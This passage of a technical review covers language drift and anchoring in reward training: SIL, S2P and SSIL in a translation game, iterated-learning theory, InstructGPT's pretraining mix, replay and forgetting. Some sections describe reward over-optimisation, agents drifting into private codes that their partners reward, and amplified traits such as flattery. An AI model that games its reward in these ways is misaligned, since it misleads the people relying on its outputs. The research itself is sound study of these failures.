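1. Copy both students to make a teacher sender and a teacher receiver.
2. Train the two teachers together on the game's reward for k₁ steps.
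3. Have the teacher sender write a message for each of a set of training inputs, always choosing the most probable next word. This is called greedy sampling.
4. Train the student sender on those messages with an ordinary supervised loss for k₂ steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the game's reward for k₂′ steps, so that it adapts to the new messages.

The updated students start the next round, and training continues until the task score stops improving. In the translation game, k₁ was 4,000, k₂ was 200 and k₂′ was 300, so a student sender made one update for every twenty its teacher made. In Kirby's work, the bottleneck was that learners saw few examples. Neural networks generalise poorly from few examples, so Lu and colleagues limited the number of imitation steps instead.

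The student sender never trains on the reward. Its loss is −log q(m|c), where *m* is the teacher's message for input *c*, so it minimises a data-first KL with the teacher's messages in place of human text. Greedy sampling gives each input exactly one message, so the labels have no entropy and the loss equals the KL.

Unlike S2P, SIL has no loss during the game that measures the distance from human text. A small change that survives one round becomes part of the starting point for the next, so small changes could add up. SIL can prevent this only if the student fails to pick up these changes when it imitates the teacher.

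The student's starting point also matters, because a student with random parameters would have no bias toward English over any other regular language. Lu and colleagues tried restarting each new student from the original pretrained model, but the task score quickly stopped rising. They settled on starting each student from the previous one, which keeps the progress on the task but also any drift that imitation hasn't removed.

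### The signalling game

Lu and colleagues first tested SIL in their toy game of naming an object's five properties. Each property has five possible values, which makes 3,125 objects and a vocabulary of 25 words. The agents learned the correct language from only ten labelled objects, then played for reward with another 30, leaving about 3,100 for testing. With more than ten labelled objects, the agents solved the game completely in the correct language, so there was no drift to study.

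Ten randomly chosen objects would cover about 22 of the 25 words, so the agents' low initial accuracy of about 65% was probably due mostly to poor generalisation rather than missing information.

SIL, S2P and reward training alone all reconstructed the 30 training objects perfectly. On the test objects, SIL scored clearly higher than the other two on both reconstruction and correct word use. S2P's language score became unstable towards the end, possibly because it had overfitted its ten labelled objects. Having so few labelled objects makes the game hard for a method that relies on human examples, so the comparison favours SIL.

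Lu and colleagues then varied the lengths of the two phases. For every value of k₂, an intermediate k₁ worked best. A reward phase that was too short ended before the teacher had learned much, and one that was too long let the teacher drift before the student imitated it. Very small values of k₂ also gave poor results, because the student didn't learn enough from its teacher.

Very large values of k₂ did no harm with greedy labels, although a student that trains for long enough was expected to copy its teacher's bad habits. When Lu and colleagues instead trained the student on the teacher's full distribution, minimising KL(teacher‖student), the language score fell as the imitation phase got longer.

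A small example shows why training on labels could make this difference. Suppose a teacher has drifted until it gives the correct word for an object a probability of 0.6 and a wrong word 0.4. Greedy sampling always picks the correct word, so the wrong one never appears in the student's training labels. A student that copies the full distribution instead learns to give the wrong word 0.4, and the next reward phase may push that above 0.5. Greedy sampling would then label every such object with the wrong word. The reward phase therefore has to end before the wrong word becomes the teacher's most likely choice, which fits the finding that k₁ should not be too large.

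An experiment with people, described in Kirby's 2017 review, found a similar contrast. Each participant copied an abstract drawing, and the next person then copied that copy. When the drawing disappeared before participants began copying it, the copies became simpler over the generations. When it stayed in view, the copies changed but remained as complex as the original.

The KL result shows that the form of the imitation matters. Lu and colleagues also take it as confirmation that SIL depends on a learning bottleneck. But in the version of SIL they recommend, longer imitation did no damage, so the choice of labels may contribute more to the filtering than the limit on steps.

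### The translation game

The larger test used the French-English-German game. The table gives averages over five runs, each taken at the point in training where the German score was highest. The third column is the NLL of the model's English under a language model trained on photo captions. The last column is how often an image model, given the English message, picked the right photograph out of 20.

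| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL of messages | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Frozen sender | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward alone | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| S2P, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| S2P, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

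Lu and colleagues write that training on reward alone raised German BLEU by 11.32 points and lowered English BLEU by 10.2, but the English score in their table implies a loss of 14.9. The drift was severe by either figure. Senders trained this way repeated full stops at the ends of sentences and, for rare words, joined fragments into strings such as "cfighting" and "acacgame".

SIL's German score was 6 points higher than with a frozen sender, while its English BLEU was the same. So the sender must have changed in ways that helped the receiver without moving its English further from the human captions on average.

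The S2P rows show a trade-off. At a weight of 0.1, the supervised loss was too weak to keep the English from drifting. At 5, it prevented the drift, but the German score was 3.65 points lower than SIL's. Lu and colleagues call this trade-off inherent to S2P and suggest that its fixed training data limit it. The supervised loss used the translated talks from pretraining, while the game used photo captions.

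At a weight of 1, however, S2P did nearly as well as SIL. Its German score was 0.9 points lower, its English score was 0.3 points higher, and its messages identified the photograph slightly more often. SIL doesn't require a search for a good weight, but it does require setting three phase lengths. The comparison also doesn't show what happens after the German score peaks.

SIL's clearest lead was in NLL, where it improved on the pretrained sender and S2P did not. Its photograph score stayed flat, so the messages became more typical English without becoming more accurate. The photograph score is a coarse measure, because the image model was right only about a fifth of the time even before the game (guessing would give 5%), but individual sentences also suggest that accuracy did not improve. For a caption about a female playing a song on "her violin", both SIL and S2P produced "a woman playing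 a piece on his violin", while the pretrained sender had written "her". A receiver can tell from "woman" whose violin it is, so this kind of mistake need not lower the reward.

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English sentences. When people could see the French source, they preferred SIL's translation to the pretrained sender's 60% of the time and to S2P's 63% of the time. When they saw only the English, they preferred the pretrained sender's to SIL's 59% of the time, even though SIL had the better NLL. None of these differences was statistically significant, and each pair of methods received only about 32 judgements with the French and 64 without it. The firm results are that people strongly preferred SIL to reward training alone and human captions to everything else.

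### What happens when imitation stops

Lu and colleagues ran two further tests of whether imitation was what protected the English. In the first, they compared each teacher with its student after the imitation phase. In most rounds, the student's English had a lower NLL than the teacher's. The student had not picked up some of the teacher's odd habits, as the theory predicts.

Part of this gain could come from sharpening, which the experiment doesn't separate from the loss of bad habits. A student trained on greedy labels learns to favour its most probable words, and text made of such words usually has a low NLL even if the student has kept all its bad habits.

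The other test ran SIL for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 reward steps (5, 10 or 15 rounds) and then continued with reward training alone. In each case the English score dropped sharply as soon as SIL stopped, while the German kept improving. So the reward still favoured drift after 15 rounds, and the imitation steps had been undoing that drift each time. SIL had not made the language more stable, and the drift was not caused by a poor starting point that a few rounds could repair.

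### When imitation amplifies the learner's biases

SIL relies on learners to lose irregularities, but what a learner loses depends on its own biases. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models a chain of learners, each learning from the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible languages. It updates the prior on the previous learner's sentences, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces sentences for the next learner. After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain started with.

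The simplest case has two languages. Suppose a learner taught in English switches to a shorthand 2% of the time, and a learner taught in the shorthand switches back 1% of the time. In the long run, the probability of English is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3

even if the first teacher spoke perfect English. The approach is slow, because each generation removes only 3% of the remaining influence of the start. After 15 generations, English still has a probability of 76%. A short experiment could therefore look safe while the chain was heading somewhere else.

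The outcome is more complicated when learners choose the single most probable language instead of sampling one, which is arguably closer to how a neural network settles on one set of parameters. Kirby's 2017 review describes a model in which such learners slightly preferred regular languages. The languages that emerged were much more regular than this preference would suggest, and the effect grew as learners saw less data. Even a very small preference had the same effect as a stronger one. This is a problem for SIL because the tight bottleneck that is supposed to filter out drift could also remove many of the irregularities in real English that an anchor ought to keep.

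Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a chain of learners can preserve its first language if the number of examples each learner receives grows with the logarithm of the generation number *t*. The chance of a learner picking up the wrong language falls exponentially with the number of examples, so logarithmic growth can make that chance shrink as fast as 1/t². The sum of 1/t² over all generations is finite, so the chance of ever losing the language can be made as small as desired.

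Lu and colleagues cite this theorem as motivation, but acknowledge that it assumes ideal Bayesian learners and that longer imitation might cause their networks to overfit. The theorem also concerns copying errors in a chain where teachers pass on what they learned, whereas SIL's teachers change their language through reward training before they teach. More faithful copying would pass those changes on.

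*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a step in which the task rules out some of the possible languages, as SIL's reward phase does. In its analysis, repeated rounds converge on the language with the highest prior probability among those the task allows. In a sender-receiver game, the reward allows any code that both agents share, so the prior determines which one emerges. A model pretrained on English starts with a strong prior for English, but each SIL student continues from the previous one, so that prior can change during training.

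To test the theory, Ren and colleagues had language models repeatedly brainstorm words for acronyms. The models already favoured short, common words. Updating their weights between rounds amplified this bias more than only showing them earlier answers as examples. A suitable restriction on which answers passed to the next round changed the outcome, which suggests that a known bias can be countered.

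*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners and describes seeded iterated learning as an attempt to close that gap. It warns that ignoring the gap risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose information about the less common parts of the original data.

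*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) looked for both the gain in structure and the collapse in two language models with seven billion parameters each. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The paper measured how closely differences in sentence structure tracked differences in meaning. This score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It followed the same pattern when the first generation learned from artificially regular text, so the early rise was not just the removal of noise. Keeping only the 70% of passages that a separate model rated best for answering questions, consistency and summarising prevented the decline, but keeping a random 70% didn't.

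SIL's reward also selects for successful communication, which may be why its English didn't decay over the rounds Lu and colleagues ran. But the comparison is limited because the separate model in this study kept reading ordinary English, while SIL's receivers adapt to their senders and may come to reward a private code.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed particular traits instead of overall structure. They gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new generation on its predecessor's output. When they used supervised training on a fresh copy of the initial model each time, the trait usually faded or stayed level. With free-standing documents as the training text, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes in the setup could also prevent growth. In one setting,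 superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned from 24 examples but nearly vanished with 26. Where a trait did grow under supervised training, the text generally became less coherent, and in one case it turned into rows of lucky emojis.

The pattern changed when Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Traits grew reliably when each generation continued from the previous model's weights, but the growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the initial model.

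*Bias Amplification* (Wang et al., 2025) found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, leaned further to the political right with each round of training on its own text. The lean kept growing even with methods that reduced model collapse. A model's output could therefore stay fluent and score well on a measure such as NLL while its bias gets worse.

SIL shares features with both of the patterns that Roe and colleagues found. Its students learn by supervised imitation, which rarely amplified a trait. But they also keep their weights from round to round, as the models with growing traits did, and every teacher has just been through another phase of reward training. Restarting from the pretrained model would be the obvious precaution, but Lu and colleagues rejected it because the task score stopped improving. They used small recurrent networks as translators and measured fluency and accuracy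 but not traits like these, so it is unclear which pattern a large model trained with SIL would follow.

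## Why joint training collapsed late, and the combined method that avoided it

The first comparison of S2P with SIL scored each run at the point where its German was best. In a follow-up the same year, Lu and colleagues ran the translation game for 200,000 steps and found that S2P's English collapsed after about 150,000. They avoided the collapse with a combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL). They proposed that a conflict between S2P's two losses caused the collapse, but their evidence is correlational.

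### The loss and the collapse

In this version of S2P, every update uses both losses at once:

L = L_game + α · L_human

L_game is the cross-entropy of the human German translation, given the sender's English. L_human is the cross-entropy on the pretraining corpus, the human translations of the TED talks, using French-English pairs for the sender and English-German pairs for the receiver. It is the plain likelihood term, without alternating phases or freezing.

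For most of the run, German improved while English stayed close to the human captions. Then English BLEU fell suddenly, and the drop was reproducible.

Lu and colleagues write that a larger α only delayed the collapse and lowered the German score. In an appendix caption they are less definite, writing that a larger α might remove the collapse, though again with worse German.

The formulas for a likelihood term suggest why a larger weight α might only delay the problem. With a fixed receiver, a message that people never write gets no probability until its reward exceeds that of the human messages by about α. In the game the receiver keeps learning, so the reward for a private code can grow until it exceeds this margin, which takes longer when α is larger. This explanation is untested, and it ignores that the supervised loss and the reward apply to different sentences.

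### Two gradients in conflict

Lu and colleagues suspect that joint training collapsed because the supervised loss used talks while the game used photo captions, and the two have different word frequencies. This mismatch could make the losses pull the sender's parameters in opposite directions.

To check this, they computed the gradient of each loss, the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, and took the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

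Early in S2P training, the cosine oscillated around zero. It began to trend negative when the English collapsed. The pattern was the same with weights of 0.5 and 0.7. Under SSIL, the cosine showed no such trend and the English did not collapse.

A little algebra shows what a negative cosine can do. Let u be the gradient of the game loss and v the gradient of the supervised loss. A small step of size η down the combined loss changes the supervised loss by approximately

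−η (α‖v‖² + u·v)

The first term in the brackets always acts to lower the supervised loss, while the second acts to raise it when the cosine is negative. The loss rises only if the second term outweighs the first, that is, when −cos(u, v) · ‖u‖ is greater than α‖v‖.

Suppose the cosine is −0.2 and the game gradient is ten times as long as the supervised one. The supervised loss rises if α is below 2 and falls if α is above 2. Changing α can therefore change whether the supervised loss rises or falls, but it can't change the sign of the cosine at a given point in training, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CORD* for a similar combination of losses. To know whether the game gradient was strong enough to raise the supervised loss, we would need the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them, and Lu and colleagues report only the angle.

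### Cause or symptom

The collapse coincided with a change in how the two losses interacted, but the correlation doesn't show which came first. Once a sender has drifted, its parameters fit human text less well, and the supervised gradient may oppose the drift. In that case, the conflict between the losses would be a result of the collapse.

Successful joint training should also eventually produce a negative cosine between the two gradients. At a minimum of the combined loss, the total gradient u + αv is zero, so unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. Noise from small batches hides much of this in practice, but a downward trend in the cosine could simply mean that the sender had run out of changes that would reduce both losses.

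The mismatch between talks and captions doesn't by itself explain why the collapse came late, because it was there from the first step. It may have mattered only after the easy improvements were gone. The cosine also doesn't directly measure what collapsed. It uses the supervised gradient, which comes from the talks, while the English BLEU score comes from the captions, so the sender could get worse at captions without getting worse at talks.

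Research on training one network for several tasks gives mixed support to the idea that conflicting gradients do harm. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which Lu and colleagues cite, says that conflict is not harmful on its own. Yu, Kumar and colleagues expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step that looks good for the dominant task then damages the other task more than its gradient predicts. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that tasks with more conflict had sharper loss surfaces, but that the effect of conflict on training loss couldn't by itself explain how well tasks transferred.

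Results from image recognition are less favourable to the gradient explanation. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found no strong correlation between conflicting gradients and whether an extra task harmed the main one. For example, weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, often conflicts with the main task but still improves performance on new data. Harm was more likely when the extra task moved the training data further from the test data. This supports the part of Lu and colleagues' hypothesis about mismatched corpora, but doesn't depend on the part about conflicting gradients.

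Conflict is also common in some kinds of training that don't collapse. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that it arises naturally when image networks learn several tasks, and that how the tasks are weighted hardly affects it. *CORD* reports a negative cosine in 48.2% of batches in one run that combined a reward with imitation of a teacher, which is about the figure two unrelated gradients would give. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in training small language models but rare in training large ones, although its tasks did not include a game reward. The translators in Lu and colleagues' experiments were small, so their gradients may not be a good guide to those of larger models.

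A more direct test would be to remove the conflict from S2P and see whether the English still collapses. Lu and colleagues didn't try this, but a program can do it by subtracting from one gradient the part that opposes the other. In *CORD*, this raised success on simulated household tasks by 1.5 to 15.9 percentage points in three training methods, and improved two of the three on a shopping task. Each result comes from one training run, and the scores measure task success, not language.

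When the supervised and reward gradients conflict, *CGL* (2026), which trains models to operate graphical interfaces, removes the part of the supervised gradient that opposes the reward. *GTA* (2025), a text classification method, keeps only the reward part of the loss. An anchor would need to protect the supervised gradient instead, because both methods would remove some or all of the human text's influence exactly when the reward was pulling the model away from it.

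### Joint losses for the teacher, imitation for the student

SSIL is the same as SIL except that the teacher trains on the S2P loss instead of the game loss alone. The student still only imitates the teacher, so human text affects it only through the teacher.

Lu and colleagues plot the results as averages over five runs. Their curves and descriptions give this ranking late in training:

| Measure | S2P | SIL | SSIL |
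|---|---|---|---|
| German BLEU | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| English BLEU | Collapses late | No late collapse | Highest at the end |
| NLL of the model's English | Worse than SIL | Good | Better still |
| NLL of human English (RealNLL) | Best | Much the worst of the three | Between the two |

SSIL therefore avoided the collapse without losing German, and did better than SIL on both kinds of NLL. Its only clear disadvantage was a worse RealNLL than S2P's. A run of 200,000 steps took 24 hours with SSIL or S2P and 18 hours with SIL, so the human text made training about a third longer.

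According to the paper, SSIL avoids the conflict because its student has a single, consistent loss. But the teacher still trains on both losses, and the teacher takes several steps for each step of imitation. SSIL's success also fits another explanation, that imitation removes some of the drift in every round, as it does in SIL, before the two losses seriously conflict.

Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler combination called MixData. The teacher trains on the game alone, and the student then imitates a mixture of the teacher's sentences and human translations from the pretraining corpus. MixData was unstable and very sensitive to the proportion of human text. They describe its best result inconsistently, writing in one place that it fell short of SSIL and in another that it needed heavy tuning to match SSIL.

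The paper's explanation is that mixing two distributions may disrupt the filtering that imitation provides. It may also matter when the human text enters the training cycle. In SSIL, it limits the teacher's drift before the teacher writes captions for the student. In MixData, the teacher has already drifted, and the student has to learn from the teacher's captions and human translations of unrelated talks together.

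### What the two NLL scores measure

The split in the results makes sense because the two NLL measures correspond to opposite directions of KL. Lu and colleagues sort methods by these same directions in an appendix to their first paper, with S2P in the data-to-model direction and a reward for probable English in the model-to-data direction.

RealNLL corresponds to the data-to-model direction of KL, and the difference in RealNLL between two methods equals the difference in their KL from the human captions. S2P, which trains directly on this kind of loss but on talks instead of captions, has the best RealNLL score.

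The NLL of the model's English corresponds to the model-to-reference direction of KL divergence, where the reference is a language model trained on COCO captions. Unlike KL, NLL leaves out the sender's entropy, so a sender can improve its score by becoming less varied, even if its KL from the reference doesn't fall.

SIL encourages this because its student learns from one greedy translation per sentence. Suppose people translate a French caption as "a man is standing" 60% of the time and "a man stands" 40% of the time, and the reference language model gives the two sentences the same probabilities. A sender that matches people scores 0.67 on both NLL and RealNLL. A student trained on greedy translations might write the first sentence 98% of the time. Its NLL would improve to 0.52, but its RealNLL would rise to 1.58 even though every sentence it writes is still a good translation.

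*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) found the same effect in text generators, where the NLL of real text rose sharply when the researchers made a model's output too uniform. *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (2019) accordingly uses the NLL of real text to measure diversity and the NLL of generated text to measure quality.

Lu and colleagues take SIL's high RealNLL as a sign that it models human language less well. That is true of the whole distribution, but part of the gap may come from lost variety rather than bad English. SSIL's intermediate score fits this reading, since its teachers stay closer to human text but its students still learn from one sentence per caption.

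S2P has the opposite problem, since its English BLEU collapsed even though it still gave human captions a higher probability than the other methods did. This can happen because RealNLL measures the probability of each word given the earlier words of a human caption, while BLEU scores sentences in which each word follows the sender's own earlier words, so one odd choice can spoil the rest.

### A shorter rerun with other results

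In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) repeated the translation game with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, instead of the recurrent networks used earlier. They trained the sender with REINFORCE. The table gives final BLEU scores, averaged over five runs.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sender | 30.8 | 36.3 |
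| Reward alone | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Penalty towards an English language model | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| S2P | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| SIL | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

S2P kept nearly all of its English and lost one point in German. SIL did worse than reward training alone on both scores, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with the researchers who developed it. Because SSIL depends on the same imitation cycle, it's uncertain whether it would work with other networks. Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't test SSIL.

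Elastic Reset, their own method, uses no human text during the game. It periodically replaces the model with a running average of its own weights, then restarts that average from the pretrained model. Resetting SIL's students directly to the pretrained model had stalled the German score, but with Elastic Reset the score recovered within 5,000 updates of the first reset.

These runs lasted 50,000 updates, a third as many as S2P took to collapse, though step counts for different networks aren't strictly comparable. Noukhovitch and colleagues consider all earlier methods insufficient over a long enough run, and note that researchers stop training before the drift becomes catastrophic.

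## Chat assistants: mixing pretraining text into reward training

In 2022, OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models to follow instructions with both anchors in the objective: a KL penalty for diverging from a supervised model and a likelihood term on pretraining text. The likelihood term restored most of the skill at translation and reading comprehension that the models had lost during reward training, while increasing the KL penalty a hundredfold did not. Developers still mix other text into reward training, but recent measurements show smaller gains.

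### Both anchors in one objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They first trained it on human-written answers. They then had people rank several answers to the same prompt, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they had the supervised model answer prompts from OpenAI's customers and used PPO, a policy-gradient method, to raise the scores its answers received from the reward model.

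The first runs of this last stage made the model worse at public language tests, so the team added updates on GPT-3's pretraining text. The resulting method closely resembles S2P, with a reward model in place of the game. Ryan Lowe, who had earlier led the comparison of S2P schedules, was one of the project's two team leads.

Training maximises

E_{x, y~π}[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E_{d~D}[log π(d)]

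Here *x* is a customer's prompt, *y* the model's answer, r the reward model's score, π₀ the supervised model and *d* a document from the pretraining data D. The average log-ratio is a model-first KL, because the answers come from the model itself. The last term is minus a data-first KL, plus a constant. Up to that constant, the objective is

expected reward − β KL(π‖π₀) − γ KL(D‖π)

The two divergences apply to different text. The penalty acts on answers to about 31,000 distinct prompts, and the likelihood term acts on whole documents with no prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. They ran 256,000 episodes of one prompt and one answer each, with eight documents per episode, or about two million in all. The reference π₀ was already partly anchored, because its supervised training included 10% pretraining text.

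### What the mix restored

The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples. F1 measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | Reward training, no mix | Reward training with mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
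| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC, questions in a conversation (F1) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag, choosing an ending (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered about three quarters of the lost performance on translation and DROP, and all of it on the other three tests. It recovered less when the prompt had no worked examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the supervised model scored only 15.8, and the model from reward training with the mix scored 15.2.

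These tests measure what a model can do, not how human its wording is. People who compared answers to customers' prompts had no strong preference between models trained with and without the mix. So the benefit was mostly on tasks customers rarely requested, which makes sense for a term that preserves what the model learned from its corpus.

Two tests of social bias come closer to measuring the distribution itself. Each gives the model pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the hard worker is called Carl or Jerome, and records the entropy of the model's choice in bits, where 1 means no preference. After reward training without the mix, the largest model's entropy fell from GPT-3's 0.410 to 0.326 on CrowS-Pairs, and from 0.735 to 0.618 on Winogender. With the mix, the values were 0.413 and 0.737, almost the same as GPT-3's.

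That held only for the bare sentences. When the prompt began with an instruction to be polite and unbiased, entropy on CrowS-Pairs was 0.243 with the mix and 0.362 for GPT-3. Few web documents open with such an instruction, which may be why the likelihood term had less influence there.

### A hundredfold KL penalty

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty, which is simpler than adding a second stream of data, could replace the pretraining text. On their smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), they set γ to zero and tried values of β up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply at large values of β. Mixing in pretraining text with a γ of 20 or more recovered both scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

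The penalty in this test pulled the model towards GPT-3 instead of the usual reference, the supervised model. This gave the penalty a better chance of restoring lost abilities, because even a perfect penalty towards the supervised model can only restore the abilities that model has. Supervised training had already lowered the SQuAD score at this size from 58.9 to 46.6. The researchers report similar results when the penalty pulls towards the supervised model.

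The likely reason for the failure is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts and still get worse at reading a passage and extracting a number. Ouyang and colleagues likewise conclude that the pretraining distribution is what matters.

This is good evidence about the choice of text but weak evidence about the direction of KL, because the mix gave the model two million pretraining documents that the penalty didn't use. A run that computed a model-first penalty on continuations of pretraining documents would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the direction, but the paper doesn't include one.

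Training still needed the KL penalty when pretraining text was mixed in. People gave poor ratings to models trained with a penalty coefficient β of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

The protection also weakened as training went on. When the researchers trained the smallest model with the mix for twice as long, its scores on SQuAD and DROP both started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

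### Replay in later models

OpenAI called the combined method PPO-ptx, and "PTX loss" has become a name for the likelihood term. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used a PTX loss in the reward training of Kimi K2, its 2025 model for chat and agent tasks. It used examples that its staff had selected by hand for quality, rather than random pretraining text, to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and overfitting to a limited set of reward tasks. K2's objective also discourages each update from moving the model far from its previous version, but that version changes during training, so only the PTX loss ties the model to a fixed reference.

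*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) measures the effect of adding pretraining text in a current setup. Its models already trained on some supervised data during reward training. These were responses from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reward training. One version of each model also trained on pretraining text, with about a tenth as many tokens as those responses. Adding this text lowered the loss on held-out pretraining text in all eight configurations, and therefore lowered the data-to-model KL. Average scores on general benchmarks rose in seven of the eight, but every change was smaller than 0.7 percentage points.

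That is far less than the 18 points of F1 that InstructGPT regained on SQuAD. The comparison measures only what the pretraining text added to the midtraining data, which may already have provided most of the anchoring. The study held the number of reward updates fixed but not the total computation, so even the small gains took extra computation.

Replay can improve performance on the new task as well as preserve old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on general web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the same total number of training steps, mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on held-out text from the new domain, even though it made the training data less like that domain. Without replay, a model would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87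 times as much new data to do as well, depending on the domain.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning and makes a model less likely to overfit a small dataset. The benefit disappeared when the model had already seen most of the new domain's data in pretraining, and replay sometimes made results worse. None of these experiments used a reward, so they support replay in reward training only indirectly.

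The web-navigation result gives another reason to doubt that replay anchors a model to human language. One of the two instruction datasets that helped there was UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by another language model, so text can stabilise training even when humans didn't write it.

### The corpus decides what the loss protects

A supervised loss on the wrong text can do more damage than reward training. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained a model on a series of new tasks. Supervised training cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, from 47.5% to 30.6%, and supervised training on all the tasks together did nearly as much harm. Reward training preserved the model's general abilities.

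This looks odd if supervised training minimises the KL direction that is supposed to cover every mode. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) examines this with simple bell-shaped distributions. In that setting, supervised training can forget less when the starting model has a single mode, but reward training forgets less when it has several, which is probably closer to a real language model.

Part of the answer is that supervised training pushes the model to cover every mode of its training data. When that data contains only the new task, the training does nothing to preserve the starting model's other modes.

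*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses this in a model that divides its probability between an old component and a new one. Supervised training on new data alone drives the old component's share to zero. If a fraction λ of the training data comes from the old distribution, the old component's optimal share is λ, because a data-first KL is lowest when the model matches the mixture. Training on a mix with 10% old data would therefore preserve 10% of the old behaviour.

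A chat assistant doesn't have to divide its probability in this way, since prompts and web documents are different contexts.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained models on mathematics with a supervised loss and a reward at the same time. Supervised training alone usually damaged general abilities, while reward training from the base model hardly affected them. Combining the two avoided the damage. The paper credits the reward with keeping the model near its original distribution, which the supervised text did in InstructGPT.

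*RL's Razor* (2025) offers an explanation that covers both cases. Across training methods, a model forgot more the further its answers on the new task had moved from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. A model trained by supervised imitation of a reward-trained model forgot no more than the reward-trained model did. Forgetting depended on how far the target text was from what the base model would already write. Human answers to a new task may be further from that than the model's own answers, and training on them would then cause more forgetting.

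InstructGPT's experiment with the hundredfold penalty is hard to reconcile with this rule, because a strong penalty should have kept the KL small and prevented most forgetting. This may be because the InstructGPT runs began from a supervised model that had already lost some abilities. Moving that model back towards GPT-3 on customers' prompts would not necessarily undo its losses on other prompts.

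### A guard against an exploited reward model

A reward model learns from a finite number of human comparisons, so it can give high scores to bad answers unlike any in its data. Training then makes such answers more likely, a problem known as reward over-optimisation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that a supervised loss can guard against this under certain conditions.

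Their simplest example has three possible answers, a, b and c, with true values of 1, 0.5 and 0. The only data is one comparison in which a person preferred a to b. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from this comparison by making the ratio π(b)/π(a) small. Its loss reaches its minimum when b has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between a and c. A model that writes the worthless c half the time can therefore still minimize the loss. If −log π(a) is added to the loss, only a model that always writes a minimizes it.

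The general argument imagines an adversary who picks the reward function. The adversary must fit the human comparisons reasonably well, but otherwise tries to make the model's answers look bad next to those of some baseline. The aim is to find the model that does best against this adversary. A supervised loss emerges in three steps:

1. Under suitable conditions, the order of the choices can be swapped, so that the adversary picks a reward function first and the model responds.
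2. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the model's best response is again π₀ exp(r/β) / Z, so r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z.
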